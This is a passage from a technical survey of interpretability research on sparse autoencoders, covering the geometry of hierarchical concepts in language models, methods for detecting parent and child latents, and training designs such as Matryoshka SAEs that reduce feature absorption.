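and let the unembedding vectors be (1, 1, −1) for the word "dog", (1, −1, 1) for "cat" and (0, 0, 0) for "sandwich". Adding a concept vector to ℓ then changes the three scores as follows:

| Vector added | "dog" | "cat" | "sandwich" |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | +1 | +1 | 0 |
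| dog | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| dog − animal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Adding the "animal" vector, (1, 0, 0), raises the odds of dogs and cats over sandwiches without changing the odds of dogs over cats. The step from "animal" to "dog" is (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to "animal", and adding it raises the odds of dogs over cats. The "dog" vector is the sum of these two vectors, so it is longer than "animal". Its cosine similarity is 0.71 with "animal" and 0.5 with "cat", because "dog" and "cat" both contain the "animal" vector.

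Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a polytope, a shape whose corners are the alternatives' vectors. Two alternatives give a line segment, three give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues prove that the polytope for k mutually exclusive alternatives must have k − 1 dimensions if the model can vary their probabilities freely. If three alternatives lay on one line, for example, no movement along that line could raise the probability of one at the end without changing the odds between the other two. In the example above, "dog" and "cat" have the same first coordinate, so the segment between them is orthogonal to "animal". The polytope for a larger set of animals would also be orthogonal to "animal".

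A child latent that has absorbed its parent adds the full "dog" vector to the activation, while a faithful one adds only "dog − animal". Park and colleagues point out that latents for the full "animal", "mammal" and "bird" vectors would be very similar and perhaps hard to separate. They suggest that "animal", "mammal − animal" and "bird − animal" would be cleaner units, and some later SAE designs build on this geometry.

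### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues ran their main test on Gemma-2B, a first-generation Gemma model with 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Most of the absorption results come from a different model, Gemma-2-2B. They took concepts from WordNet and matched each one with all the vocabulary words that fall under it, including plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. After dropping concepts with fewer than 50 words, they had 593 noun and 364 verb concepts.

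For each concept, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis to find a direction along which the concept's words have nearly the same value. The average of those values set the length of the concept's vector. They estimated the vector from 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. On the scale they used, the theory predicts 1 for words that fall under the concept and 0 for all others. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words' scores fell to about 0.

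They then tested steering on three pairs of contrasts. Adding the step from "plant" to "animal" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the gap between reptiles and mammals by only −0.06. The other two pairs gave similar results, with changes of 9.83 and 14.42 in the parent contrast and of 0.38 and −0.15 in the child contrast. Individual word pairs in the child contrasts varied more than these averages suggest. Their standard deviation was between 1.1 and 1.5, and a change of 1.2 in a score gap multiplies the odds by more than three. The change doesn't depend on the text the model is reading, so this tests how the stored vectors relate to one another, not how the model behaves on real passages.

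The most important result for a hierarchy is that the parent vector was nearly orthogonal to the step from parent to child, with cosines close to 0 across the noun concepts. Verbs showed the same pattern, and results on LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar. The pattern held only in whitened coordinates, and the cosines moved away from 0 when the vectors were centred but not whitened. SAEs normally use ordinary dot products on unwhitened activation vectors, so the result provides little direct evidence about the angles between decoder directions.

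### How much comes from whitening and high dimension

Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine typically about 0.02 in absolute value. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this near-orthogonality and the whitening step explain the results of Park and colleagues, regardless of what the concepts mean.

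Golechha and colleagues begin with a vocabulary of six letters in a six-dimensional space. Whitening makes the six vectors exactly orthogonal. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and divide the bleggs into three further made-up kinds. The orthogonality relations hold exactly for this invented hierarchy, and they would hold for any other. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all of its token vectors orthogonal, but Golechha and colleagues expect most of them to be nearly orthogonal.

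They also reran the original code on new categories, including five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated words each, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories produced the same orthogonal pattern and polytopes as the animal categories, and so did animal categories with a random, untrained unembedding matrix. The polytopes are therefore weak evidence, because a handful of random vectors in a large space will almost always form the corners of one.

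Golechha and colleagues also tested emotion words. Words for joy had values spread around zero along the "sadness" direction, although one might expect opposites to have negative values. The researchers conclude that a transformation that makes opposites look unrelated is a poor tool for studying models. But Park and colleagues' definition predicts this result, because it implies that every word that isn't about sadness should have a value of zero, including both opposites like "bliss" and unrelated words like "sandwich". The disagreement is therefore about whether the definition is a good one.

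Park and colleagues anticipated part of the objection and included several controls. In one, they replaced the parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from 0. This control is weaker than it looks, because subtracting any unrelated vector can have that effect. If a child vector c and an unrelated vector q are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between c − q and q is −0.71. A value near 0 therefore shows that the child vector contains the parent vector, which can happen for an uninteresting reason.

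The step from a parent category to its child can be orthogonal to the parent simply because their word lists overlap. Park and colleagues give the example of a child category with "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a parent that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Suppose the six word vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and each category's vector is the average of its words. The parent's dot product with itself is 6 × 1/36, or 1/6. The child's dot product with the parent is 3 × 1/3 × 1/6, also 1/6. The step from parent to child is therefore orthogonal to the parent, even though the categories are meaningless. As expected, the step stayed orthogonal to the parent in Gemma-2B even after they shuffled the unembedding vectors.

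To remove the overlap effect, they estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine then moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 for the real ones. The shuffled result is consistent with chance. If the word vectors are random and we again use averages, the expected cosine is about −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 when it has three times as many. The real vectors avoid this drop because an "animal" vector estimated from some animal words also fits animal words outside the sample, which would not happen with a nonsense category.

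An orthogonal vocabulary also would not produce the similarity between siblings, because two categories with no words in common would have orthogonal vectors. In Gemma-2B, concepts with a common parent, such as "mammal" and "bird", had clearly similar vectors, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling. The WordNet test therefore gives good evidence that the words under a broad concept share a component and that the narrower concepts inherit it. It gives much weaker evidence that the right angles specifically encode hierarchy.

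### A simpler source for the same geometry

Nava and Wyart show in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that even the shared component can arise from how often words appear near one another, without the model treating hierarchy in a special way. They start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, after allowing for how common each word is. This excess co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between the two words.

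The geometry of simple word embeddings such as word2vec depends only on how often words co-occur. Nava and Wyart prove that the main directions of variation in these embeddings are ordered from coarse distinctions to fine ones. In a small tree of organisms, the first direction has the same sign for every word. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Splits near the top of the tree come earlier because they involve more words and so account for more of the variation.

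They checked this on many trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. The main directions in both word2vec and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B matched the prediction far better than they did with shuffled words, and the match in Gemma held with or without whitening. They then repeated Park and colleagues' orthogonality test with independent 70% samples. Vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve gave cosines close to 0, as Gemma's vectors did, while shuffled parents did not.

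Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to the model, but that its usefulness is not why it arises. Their theory covers word2vec-style embeddings and leaves out words with several meanings, so it doesn't explain how a transformer learns the same arrangement. Still, the theory implies that the geometry is a poor indicator of whether the model uses "animal" as a category when it processes text about dogs.

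### Inside the network

Both studies concern the unembedding vectors at the model's output, whereas the SAEs in the absorption experiments were trained on activation vectors from earlier layers. Park and colleagues say that their whitening method works only at the final layer, and they leave the geometry of the internal layers as an open question. Their method also needs concepts whose members are single tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) address both limits in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* by studying intermediate layers and multi-token pairs such as Babe Ruth and "baseball player". According to Nava and Wyart, they found that a linear transformation can predict a broader concept's representation from a narrower one's. Park and colleagues' geometry would allow this, since a linear map can keep the parent's component and discard the orthogonal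 step, but so would many other arrangements.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a closer match. The cosine between parent and child vectors averaged about 0.72 across WordNet pairs and layers, and the step from parent to child was orthogonal to the parent at every layer. The step is therefore almost as long as the parent vector, as in the three-dimensional example. But overlap between word lists could produce both results. If a concept's vector is the average of its examples and the child has half of the parent's examples, random vectors also give an orthogonal step, with a parent–child cosine of 0.71. The result is strong evidence only if it holds when the parent and child vectors are computed from separate samples.

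### Features that need more than one dimension

Some families of concepts have an order that a polytope can't represent if its corners are all the same distance apart. The best-known example is the days of the week, which lie around a circle in activation space according to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025). A circle needs only two dimensions, whereas seven alternatives that can vary freely would need six.

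If the seven days sit at the corners of a regular simplex, every pair is equally far apart. If they are evenly spaced around a circle, the distance between two days depends on how many days separate them. Measured from the circle's centre, Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, while Monday and Thursday have one of −0.90. A model that had only the circle could not make Wednesday more likely without also favouring Tuesday and Thursday over Saturday and Sunday. "Wednesday" would therefore fail Park and colleagues' definition of a cleanly represented concept, even though the circle represents the days well.

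Co-occurrence may also explain why some concepts form circles. Nava and Wyart cite earlier work in which words that differ along a continuous attribute form smooth shapes in embedding space. Months of the year form a circle because seasons repeat, and cities form a map because they differ in latitude and longitude.

A family of concepts arranged in a circle has a broad member, such as "day of the week" or "month", but it may have no natural set of narrower ones. An SAE can cover the circle with latents for successive stretches of it. For time of year, a narrow SAE might learn four latents and a wider one twelve, and neither number would be a count of the model's features. The latents would also differ along a shared scale, which is closer to what philosophers call a dimension of determination than to a list of separate kinds.

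### Clusters of decoder directions

In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li and colleagues studied the overall arrangement of SAE latents by treating each decoder direction as a point in space. They grouped latents that tend to fire together and found that latents in the same group also lie much closer together than they would in a random arrangement. For example, latents for mathematics and code form their own region, which the paper calls a "lobe" by analogy with the brain.

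Under Park and colleagues' geometry, we would expect some clustering. If the latents for "dog" and "cat" write the full concept vectors, they point in similar directions because both include the "animal" component. If they write only the difference between each concept's vector and the "animal" vector, they need not be similar to each other or to the "animal" latent. A tight family of latents may therefore mean that each child latent includes its parent's component, as in absorption.

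Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which latent in a cluster is the broader parent, or whether the cluster has one at all. Two latents for different parts of a computer program may be close because they fire in the same documents, although neither is a kind of the other.

Li and colleagues also found that a few directions account for much of the variation among the points, and that this imbalance is greatest in the middle layers. The imbalance raises the typical size of the cosine between two unrelated latents. In a space of 2,048 dimensions with equal spread, that size is about 0.02, but it would be about 0.1 if the variation were confined to 100 dimensions. A cosine that would be remarkable under equal spread may therefore be ordinary, so the right baseline for a pair of latents is other pairs from the same SAE.

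## How are parent and child latents found in a trained autoencoder?

Researchers have to infer a hierarchy among a trained SAE's latents from the decoder directions, from a record of which latents fire on which inputs, or from both. Comparing decoder directions is the easiest method because it needs no data, but it is also the weakest.

### Similarity of decoder directions

If the decoder directions dₚ and d꜀ of two latents have length 1, their cosine similarity is dₚ · d꜀. A researcher can rank all other latents by their cosine similarity to a given latent and treat the most similar ones as possible relatives. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which of two latents is the parent.

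Ranking by similarity can also miss a pair that the SAE has represented well. In the earlier two-feature example, where p stands for "animal" and c for what "dog" adds, the two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0 under the faithful code and 0.71 under the absorbing one. A search for similar decoder directions would therefore find the pair only under the absorbing code.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) used SAEs for layer 5 of GPT-2 small and collected all the pairs in which one latent fired on every token that activated the other. In a TopK SAE, the average absolute cosine between the paired latents' decoder directions was 0.060. Two random directions in that model's 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.03, so most of these pairs would be hard to find by similarity. But some of the pairs are probably unrelated in meaning, so the average doesn't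 show that true parents and children are orthogonal.

Encoder directions are also of little help in finding parent and child latents. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that the encoder directions of a latent and the broader latent containing it were nearly orthogonal. They attribute the containment to how the data are distributed.

### Activation coverage

Most methods start from which tokens each latent fires on. The simplest measure is activation coverage, the fraction of the tokens activating the child that also activate the parent. Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000 tokens, an animal latent fires on 100, a dog latent fires on 20, and both fire on 19. The animal latent's coverage of the dog latent is 19/20, or 0.95, while the dog latent's coverage of the animal latent is 19/100, or 0.19. With a threshold of 0.9, the animal latent counts as a parent of the dog latent, but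 not the reverse.

The gap between 0.95 and 0.19 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both fractions have the same numerator and their ratio is just 100/20, the ratio of the two firing counts. The latent that fires more often always covers a larger fraction of the other, whatever the two latents mean. Coverage can therefore show which latent is broader only once there is reason to think the two are related. Comparing coverage with chance gives part of that reason. The animal latent fires on 10% of all tokens, so if the latents were unrelated it would cover about two of the 20 dog tokens, but it covers 19.

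Small counts are another source of error. A latent whose true coverage is 0.80 would cover at least 19 of 20 firings about 7% of the time. An SAE may have tens of thousands of candidate parents for each child, so a few are likely to pass by chance unless the sample is large.

### Masked cosine similarity

Coverage gives a parent's faintest firing the same weight as its strongest. Masked cosine similarity takes the strengths into account. It uses only the inputs on which the child fires, lists the two latents' activations on those inputs, and computes the cosine similarity between the lists:

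Σ zₚz꜀ / (√Σ zₚ² × √Σ z꜀²)

Here zₚ and z꜀ are the activations of the parent and the child, and every sum runs over the inputs on which the child fires. Replacing each nonzero activation with 1 turns the formula into the square root of coverage. The result is 0.97 for the animal and dog latents, and it ranks candidate parents in the same order as coverage.

Cao and colleagues compared four versions of the score, which differed in whether they used activation strengths and whether they were scaled by the latents' maximum activations. On their own stricter test, the unscaled binary version gave the best pairs at every sparsity level, and the scaled version that used strengths gave the worst.

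The formula suggests why activation strengths may not help. It lowers a true parent's score for firing unevenly, and it can give an unrelated latent a high score for firing evenly, however faintly. Suppose the dog latent fires at 1.0 on four tokens. A partly absorbed animal latent that fires at 4, 4, 1 and 1 on them scores 0.86, even though it fires on all four. An unrelated latent that fires at 0.01 on all four scores a perfect 1, because a cosine ignores the overall size of the numbers.

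### False parents

Cao and colleagues found two clear false parents in their Tree SAEs for GPT-2 small. In a Tree SAE, a child latent can fire only when its assigned parent does. One of the false parents, latent 3098, fires on 20% of tokens. Its decoder direction is close to the direction along which the model's activation vectors vary most. Sun and colleagues had already described dense latents of this type. Cao and colleagues could find no meaning in the tokens that activate latent 3098, yet it had perfect coverage of most of the interpretable latents under it.

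Latent 3098's firing rate alone does not explain this coverage, since it would give the latent only about 20% coverage of an unrelated one. Its coverage is five times that, so dividing coverage by the firing rate would still make it look like a strong parent. The tree design may be partly responsible, because it forces perfect coverage on every pair it assigns, even if the two latents have nothing in common.

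The other false parent, latent 1343, responds to expressions of time such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays, and is not dense. By coverage, it has three children, two of which respond to more specific expressions of time. The third, latent 15275, fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent is only weakly active on those words, but coverage counts any activation above zero.

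Requiring the parent to fire above a minimum strength would probably remove the political latent. It would also remove some true pairs, because partial absorption makes a true parent fire weakly on the inputs its child represents.

Limiting how often the parent can fire removes many false pairs, though not the time latent's. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write one rule for a contained latent and another for the smallest latent containing it. They counted the pair as a true kind and subkind if the broader rule accepted the narrower latent's tokens and the narrower rule rejected the rest of the broader latent's tokens. The pass rate was 70% when the containing latent fired on under 1% of tokens, 32% when it fired on 1–10%, and 3% above that, with about 40 pairs in each group. No pair passed when they swapped the containing latent for another of the same size, so size alone is not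 enough to pass the test.

### The reconstruction condition

To test whether a parent and child have related meanings, Cao and colleagues add a condition on decoder directions. They train a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child latent fires from all other tokens, and treat the probe's direction d* as the true direction of the child concept. The pair's reconstruction score is

min(d* · d꜀, d* · dₚ)

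Taking the minimum means both latents must point toward the child concept. A dog latent and an animal latent should both help rebuild the vector for a dog, but a latent for political parties should not.

In the experiments, a pair passes if both decoder directions are among the five that align best with the probe, out of about 24,000 in the dictionary. The dense latent 3098 does badly on this test. For the ten children with the highest coverage, its alignment with the probe ranked only within the top 20,000. The time latent aligned well with the probes for its two time-related children, but much less well with the probe for its political child.

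Alignment isn't enough on its own either. A latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" had the decoder direction that aligned second best with the probe for a "Monday" latent, and the time latent came third. Alignment alone would make "Monday" a child of the number-prefix latent, so Cao and colleagues also require coverage.

Using the probe assumes, among other things, that the child concept has a single linear direction. It also assumes that the child latent's firings correctly label that concept, since these are the only labels the probe is trained on. If the dog latent also fires on wolves, the probe will be trained to detect both dogs and wolves.

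The least obvious assumption is that the probe's direction includes the part of the vector that the child shares with its parent. A classifier can work without that part. In the two-feature example, the dog latent fires on p + c and stays off on p and on the zero vector. The straight boundary that separates these cases with the widest margin has the direction c, with no p component, because the presence of an animal doesn't distinguish dogs from other animals. With that probe, the animal latent's alignment is 0, and a true pair fails the condition. A cruder probe, the average dog-token vector minus the average vector of all other tokens, has the direction 0.64p + 0.77c. This gives the animal latent an alignment of 0.64, and the pair scores well.

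The same difficulty explains why Cao and colleagues don't use the child's encoder direction in place of a probe. They derive that training makes this direction nearly orthogonal to the parent's decoder direction, so a test using it would reject true and false parents alike. But in a ReLU SAE, the encoder direction and its bias separate the inputs that activate the child from all others without error, so a probe that fitted the child's activations well enough could arrive at the same direction. The time latent ranked third for "Monday", which suggests that their probes kept some of the shared component. How much a probe keeps, and therefore the pair's score, probably depends on how the probe was trained.

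Cao and colleagues also report that, among 100 randomly chosen parents in TopK SAEs, candidate children with higher coverage passed the reconstruction test more often. So the two conditions tend to agree, but neither is an independent check on meaning. The probe test also takes a lot of computation because it needs a new classifier for every candidate child.

### True pairs that absorption hides

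Absorption causes the opposite error. It can reduce a true pair's coverage to zero, as the two-feature example showed, and even partial absorption can reduce it substantially. If the animal latent stops firing on 12 of the 19 tokens it shared with the dog latent, coverage drops from 19/20 (0.95) to 7/20 (0.35). A threshold low enough to keep this pair would also let in many unrelated ones.

Such drops occur in real SAEs, and their size depends on L0. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the main latent for a letter fires when a narrower latent for that letter does, using TopK SAEs with 65k latents for Gemma-2-2B. The rate was 0.41 at an L0 of 40, 0.91 at 160 and 0.99 at 640. With a threshold of 0.9, the average pair would fail in the sparsest of these SAEs and pass in the other two.

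The high figure at an L0 of 640 is misleading, however, because a letter's main latent fired on at least half the tokens of nearly nine letters on average. It would therefore cover narrower latents for unrelated letters. Comparing hierarchies from SAEs with different L0 is risky, since true parents are lost when L0 is low and false ones appear when it is high.

In a TopK SAE, a parent latent often has a positive encoder value even when it doesn't fire. At an L0 of 20, the letter's main latent had a positive encoder value on 85–96% of the tokens where only the narrower latent fired, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The main latent failed to fire because other latents had higher values. Counting positive encoder values instead of firings might therefore recover some of the hidden pairs, although Zhang and colleagues present the finding as an explanation of the gaps, not as a way to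 detect parents.

The reconstruction score doesn't depend on whether the parent fires. With the cruder probe from the two-feature example, the score is 0.64 for both the faithful and the absorbing code. But Cao and colleagues require a pair to pass both the reconstruction test and the coverage test, so they still miss pairs that fail the coverage test because of absorption.

### From pairs to a graph

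To get a hierarchy for a whole dictionary, researchers compute a score for every pair of latents and draw an arrow wherever it passes a threshold. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, use a form of coverage that gives more weight to inputs on which the child fires strongly:

(sum of C's activations where P also fires) / (sum of all C's activations)

If the dog latent fires equally strongly on all 20 of its tokens, the score is again 0.95. If it fires at 10 on the one token that the animal latent misses and at 1 on the other 19, the score is 19/29, or 0.66. Missing a strong firing of the child therefore lowers the parent's score more than missing a faint one, which may be noise.

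Wittenmayer and colleagues applied this to an SAE with 8,192 latents for the image model CLIP. They trained it on vectors for small patches of each image instead of one vector for the whole image. A cow and the field it stands in often appear in the same picture, so with whole-image vectors "field" could become a parent of "cow". Patch vectors remove this false link because the cow and the field mostly occupy different patches. A turtle's shell occupies patches that also belong to the turtle, so the method can still find "turtle" as the parent of "shell".

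In a user study, people rated most of the resulting pairs as mostly or fully related. These ratings didn't show which latent in each pair was broader, so the researchers also asked a GPT-5.5 model to judge that. Among pairs whose latents had already been judged consistent and related, the model agreed with the graph about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Grandien and colleagues built their graphs with the same formula and a threshold of 0.9. They dropped latents that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images and top-level latents with fewer than five descendants. To deal with dense latents, they removed any latent whose children made up at least 5% of the dictionary (about 307 of 6,144 latents). This rule would remove a genuine "animal" latent with 310 true children but keep a dense latent with 300 false ones. For CLIP they used whole-image vectors, so the problem of the cow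 and the field applies. They list groups of latents that merely occur together among the typical failures.

In a TopK SAE trained on CLIP, about a third of the latents were in the graph. For a matching-pursuit SAE, the graph was empty. This type of SAE rebuilds a vector in steps, with each new latent reconstructing part of what the earlier ones left over, so latents with similar directions seldom fire together. The empty graph therefore shows only that the latents' firings don't overlap, and the SAE could still have broad and narrow latents. Masked cosine similarity did produce a graph for the same SAE, but Grandien and colleagues found no sensible ordering from general to specific in it.

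O'Neill, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, build a tree of latents. They count how often each pair of latents fires together, adjust the counts for how often each latent fires, and drop weak links. They then compute a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that can connect the latents without forming a loop. To find each group of related latents, which they call a feature family, they start from a latent with no parent and follow the links downward.

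The ban on loops discards some true links. For example, the tree has to drop one of the four links that connect "corgi" to "animal" through "dog" and "Welsh breed". O'Neill and colleagues expect the children in a family to fire often with their parent but rarely with one another, which provides a useful check on the method. Two duplicate latents for dogs would fail this check because they fire together. A true family of parts might also fail, since a wheel and a windscreen often appear with the same car, so the check suits kinds better than parts.

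### Concept lattices

The methods so far compare latents two at a time. Zhang and colleagues use formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that orders whole groups of inputs by the properties they share. It starts from a table of which latents fire on which inputs:

| Input | Animal latent | Dog latent | Welsh-breed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| corgi | fires | fires | fires |
| poodle | fires | fires | – |
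| Welsh pony | fires | – | fires |
| cat | fires | – | – |

Let f(A) be the set of latents that fire on every input in a set A, and let g(M) be the set of inputs on which every latent in a set M fires. A formal concept is a pair (A, M) for which f(A) = M and g(M) = A, so neither set can grow without the other shrinking.

The table has four such pairs, and ordering them by inclusion gives a concept lattice. The broadest pair contains all four inputs and the animal latent. Below it are the two dogs, with the animal and dog latents, and the two Welsh breeds, with the animal and Welsh-breed latents. The corgi, with all three latents, is below both. The lattice keeps both parents of "corgi" and includes "corgi" even though no latent stands for corgis alone.

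Such combinations can be informative in a real SAE. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of latents that fired together far more often than chance and had a language model describe the tokens each pair shared. A short rule described the shared tokens well for 31% of the pairs. For example, one latent responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs of sorting and arranging, and their shared tokens were verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete". For six of the pairs, the shared tokens had no describable pattern.

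The exact definition is too strict when latents fire noisily. If the dog latent missed the corgi in the table, the corgi would be placed only under "Welsh breed". Zhang and colleagues therefore relaxed the definition when they looked for human concepts in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They assigned each concept to the smallest latent that fired on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. Using only the tokens shared by all the latents that passed this threshold worked much worse, because those shared tokens usually no longer included most of the concept's tokens.

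They used this rule to test whether the SAEs preserve hierarchies that are certain to hold. Most of their concepts came from spelling, where every token that starts with "tw" necessarily starts with "t". They checked 58,104 pairs of a narrower and a broader concept across 36 SAEs. Tokens of the narrower concept usually activated the broader concept's latent (in 96% of cases for prefixes), but the narrower concept's latent lay inside the broader concept's latent in only 0.8% of pairs.

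In 39% of pairs, both concepts had the same latent. For instance, "wa" and "w" shared one, so this rule detected no distinction between them in the SAE. In another 29%, each concept had its own latent, but neither latent contained the other. This would rarely happen by chance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the narrower concept with a random selection of the broader concept's tokens, it happened in 1.4% of cases, compared with 27% for real prefixes.

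The prefix "tw" shows how this happens. The latents for single letters tend to respond to a letter near the start of a token, not only in first place. The latent for B, for example, also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". Tokens that start with "tw" therefore fall under both T and W. The rule places the prefix under the smallest latent that covers it, which is W because the W latent fires on fewer tokens than the T latent. This result is partly due to the decision to give each concept a single latent, because the full lattice would keep both parents.

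Hierarchies of meaning failed in a similar way. The SAEs had latents for word lists such as the weekdays, but in 60% of the pairings of a list with its broader group (weekdays with "time", for example), neither latent contained the other. The figure was 13% when random selections from the group replaced the lists.

The lattice also gives a different picture of absorption. Zhang and colleagues identified 7,067 latents that took over tokens from a letter's main latent, and none of them lay inside it. This is partly by construction, since a latent that fires where its parent doesn't can't be fully contained in it. But about half of these latents' tokens didn't start with the letter. In one SAE, a latent took over from the S latent on 306 tokens, such as "stasis". It responds to "st" anywhere in a token, as in "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with S. A method that looks for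 a child inside its parent would be right to reject this pair, because "contains st" is not a narrower version of "starts with S".

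## Can an autoencoder be trained to learn a hierarchy?

Ordinary training favours gaps in broad latents, so several groups have changed the loss or the encoder to let the autoencoder keep broad latents alongside narrow ones. Their designs differ in how much of the hierarchy the autoencoder has to learn. Some only raise the loss when a broad latent stops firing, while others prevent a child latent from firing without its parent.

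### Nested losses

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed only the loss. Their SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has an ordinary encoder and decoder, but its latents have a fixed order, and the early ones must also rebuild the vector without the later ones. Let x̂(j) be the reconstruction from the first j latents:

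x̂(j) = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zⱼdⱼ

For Gemma-2-2B, they used 65,536 latents with cut-offs after 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. This gives five nested SAEs, and the loss is the sum of their errors, plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing:

‖x − x̂(2,048)‖² + ‖x − x̂(6,144)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(65,536)‖²

The first 2,048 latents affect all five errors, while the last 34,816 affect only the final one. All five reconstructions use the same sparse code, which BatchTopK produces by applying TopK's limit across a whole batch.

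The earlier two-feature example, with a parent feature p on 20% of tokens and its child c on 5%, shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose a cut-off falls between the parent latent and the child latent, so that the inner SAE has only the parent latent:

| | Faithful code | Absorbing code |
|---|---|---|
| Inner SAE's error on p + c | 1 (misses c) | 2 (misses both) |
| Inner SAE's average error | 0.05 | 0.10 |
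| Full SAE's average error | 0 | 0 |
| Average L0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

An ordinary SAE is trained only on the quantities in the last two rows, which favour absorption. In a Matryoshka SAE, absorption doubles the inner error, because the inner dictionary doesn't include the child latent that would write "animal" when the animal latent stays off.

With an L1 penalty, slight absorption still lowers the loss. If the parent latent fires at 1 − δ on p + c, the inner error on that token rises by only δ², while the penalty falls in proportion to δ. For small λ, the best δ is about λ, so the parent latent still fires, but slightly too weakly.

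The protection depends on where the latents end up in the order. If the parent and child latents are in the same group, every loss includes both or neither, so the incentive to absorb is the same as in an ordinary SAE.

The parent latent also has to come first, but the loss doesn't directly reward generality. An inner SAE reduces its error most by representing whatever contributes most to the squared length of the vectors, which depends on both frequency and strength. If c had strength 3 instead of 1, it would contribute 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, compared with 0.20 for p, and a single inner latent would point mainly toward the child. This reversal probably wouldn't happen with spelling. The latent for "short" writes other information about eight times as strongly as the S direction, so that information counts 64 times as much in a squared error, but words that start with S are far more than 64 times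 as common as variants of "short".

### What Matryoshka SAEs recover

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on synthetic data with a known tree of features in 20 dimensions, where a child feature could occur only with its parent. They drew ten cut-offs at random for each batch. In a standard SAE with one latent per feature, the parent latents stopped firing whenever a child was present. The Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing, and its decoder directions matched the true features apart from small overlaps.

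They found the same contrast in a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the closest matching latent skipped many instances of "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the two names, but its latent for female names did not skip them in this way.

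For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens and used the first-letter test. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The loss of two percentage points is small, and some loss is expected because absorption is an efficient way to use a limited number of active latents. With the reconstructions fed back into it, Gemma predicted text about equally well with either SAE at larger L0, but not at smaller L0. Training took about 50% longer with five nested SAEs.

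Matryoshka latents also shared less information with one another. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of each type of SAE, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, as Leask and colleagues had done to find conjunctions. At the largest width they tried, 36,864 latents, the second SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in the BatchTopK ones. Composed and absorbing latents both repeat parts of other latents, so the lower figure is consistent with a reduction in either kind.

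The first-letter test is a favourable case for this design because its child latents mostly stand for single words. These latents are rare enough to fall in the later groups, well away from the latents for letters. A pair such as "dog" and "animal" is closer in frequency and more likely to share a group. On a model trained on chess games, where the researchers could check latents against the board, Matryoshka SAEs were no better than other types at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that this model's 512 dimensions may be too few for a high L0.

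*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that, even when the order is stable, nested training does not guarantee the same useful latents across runs or sparsity levels.

### Hedging in the inner levels

The argument that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption assumes that the inner SAE represents the parent feature cleanly. But the inner SAE is narrow, and narrow SAEs mix correlated features into one latent, which is called hedging. In their paper on hedging, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

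The two-feature example gives an idea of the size of the trade. Tilt the parent latent's direction from p toward c by an angle θ. The inner error is the same as for an SAE with one latent, 0.15 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ). In the full SAE, the child latent can correct the tilt on tokens with both features, but nothing corrects it on tokens with only the parent, so the full error is 0.15 sin²θ. The total is

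0.30 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

The angle is lowest at about 9 degrees, compared with 17 degrees for the SAE with only one latent, so the full reconstruction reduces hedging but does not remove it. Hedging gets worse with more levels. If the parent latent is in the first of five groups and the child latent is in the last, four of the five errors leave out the child latent, and the best angle rises to about 14 degrees.

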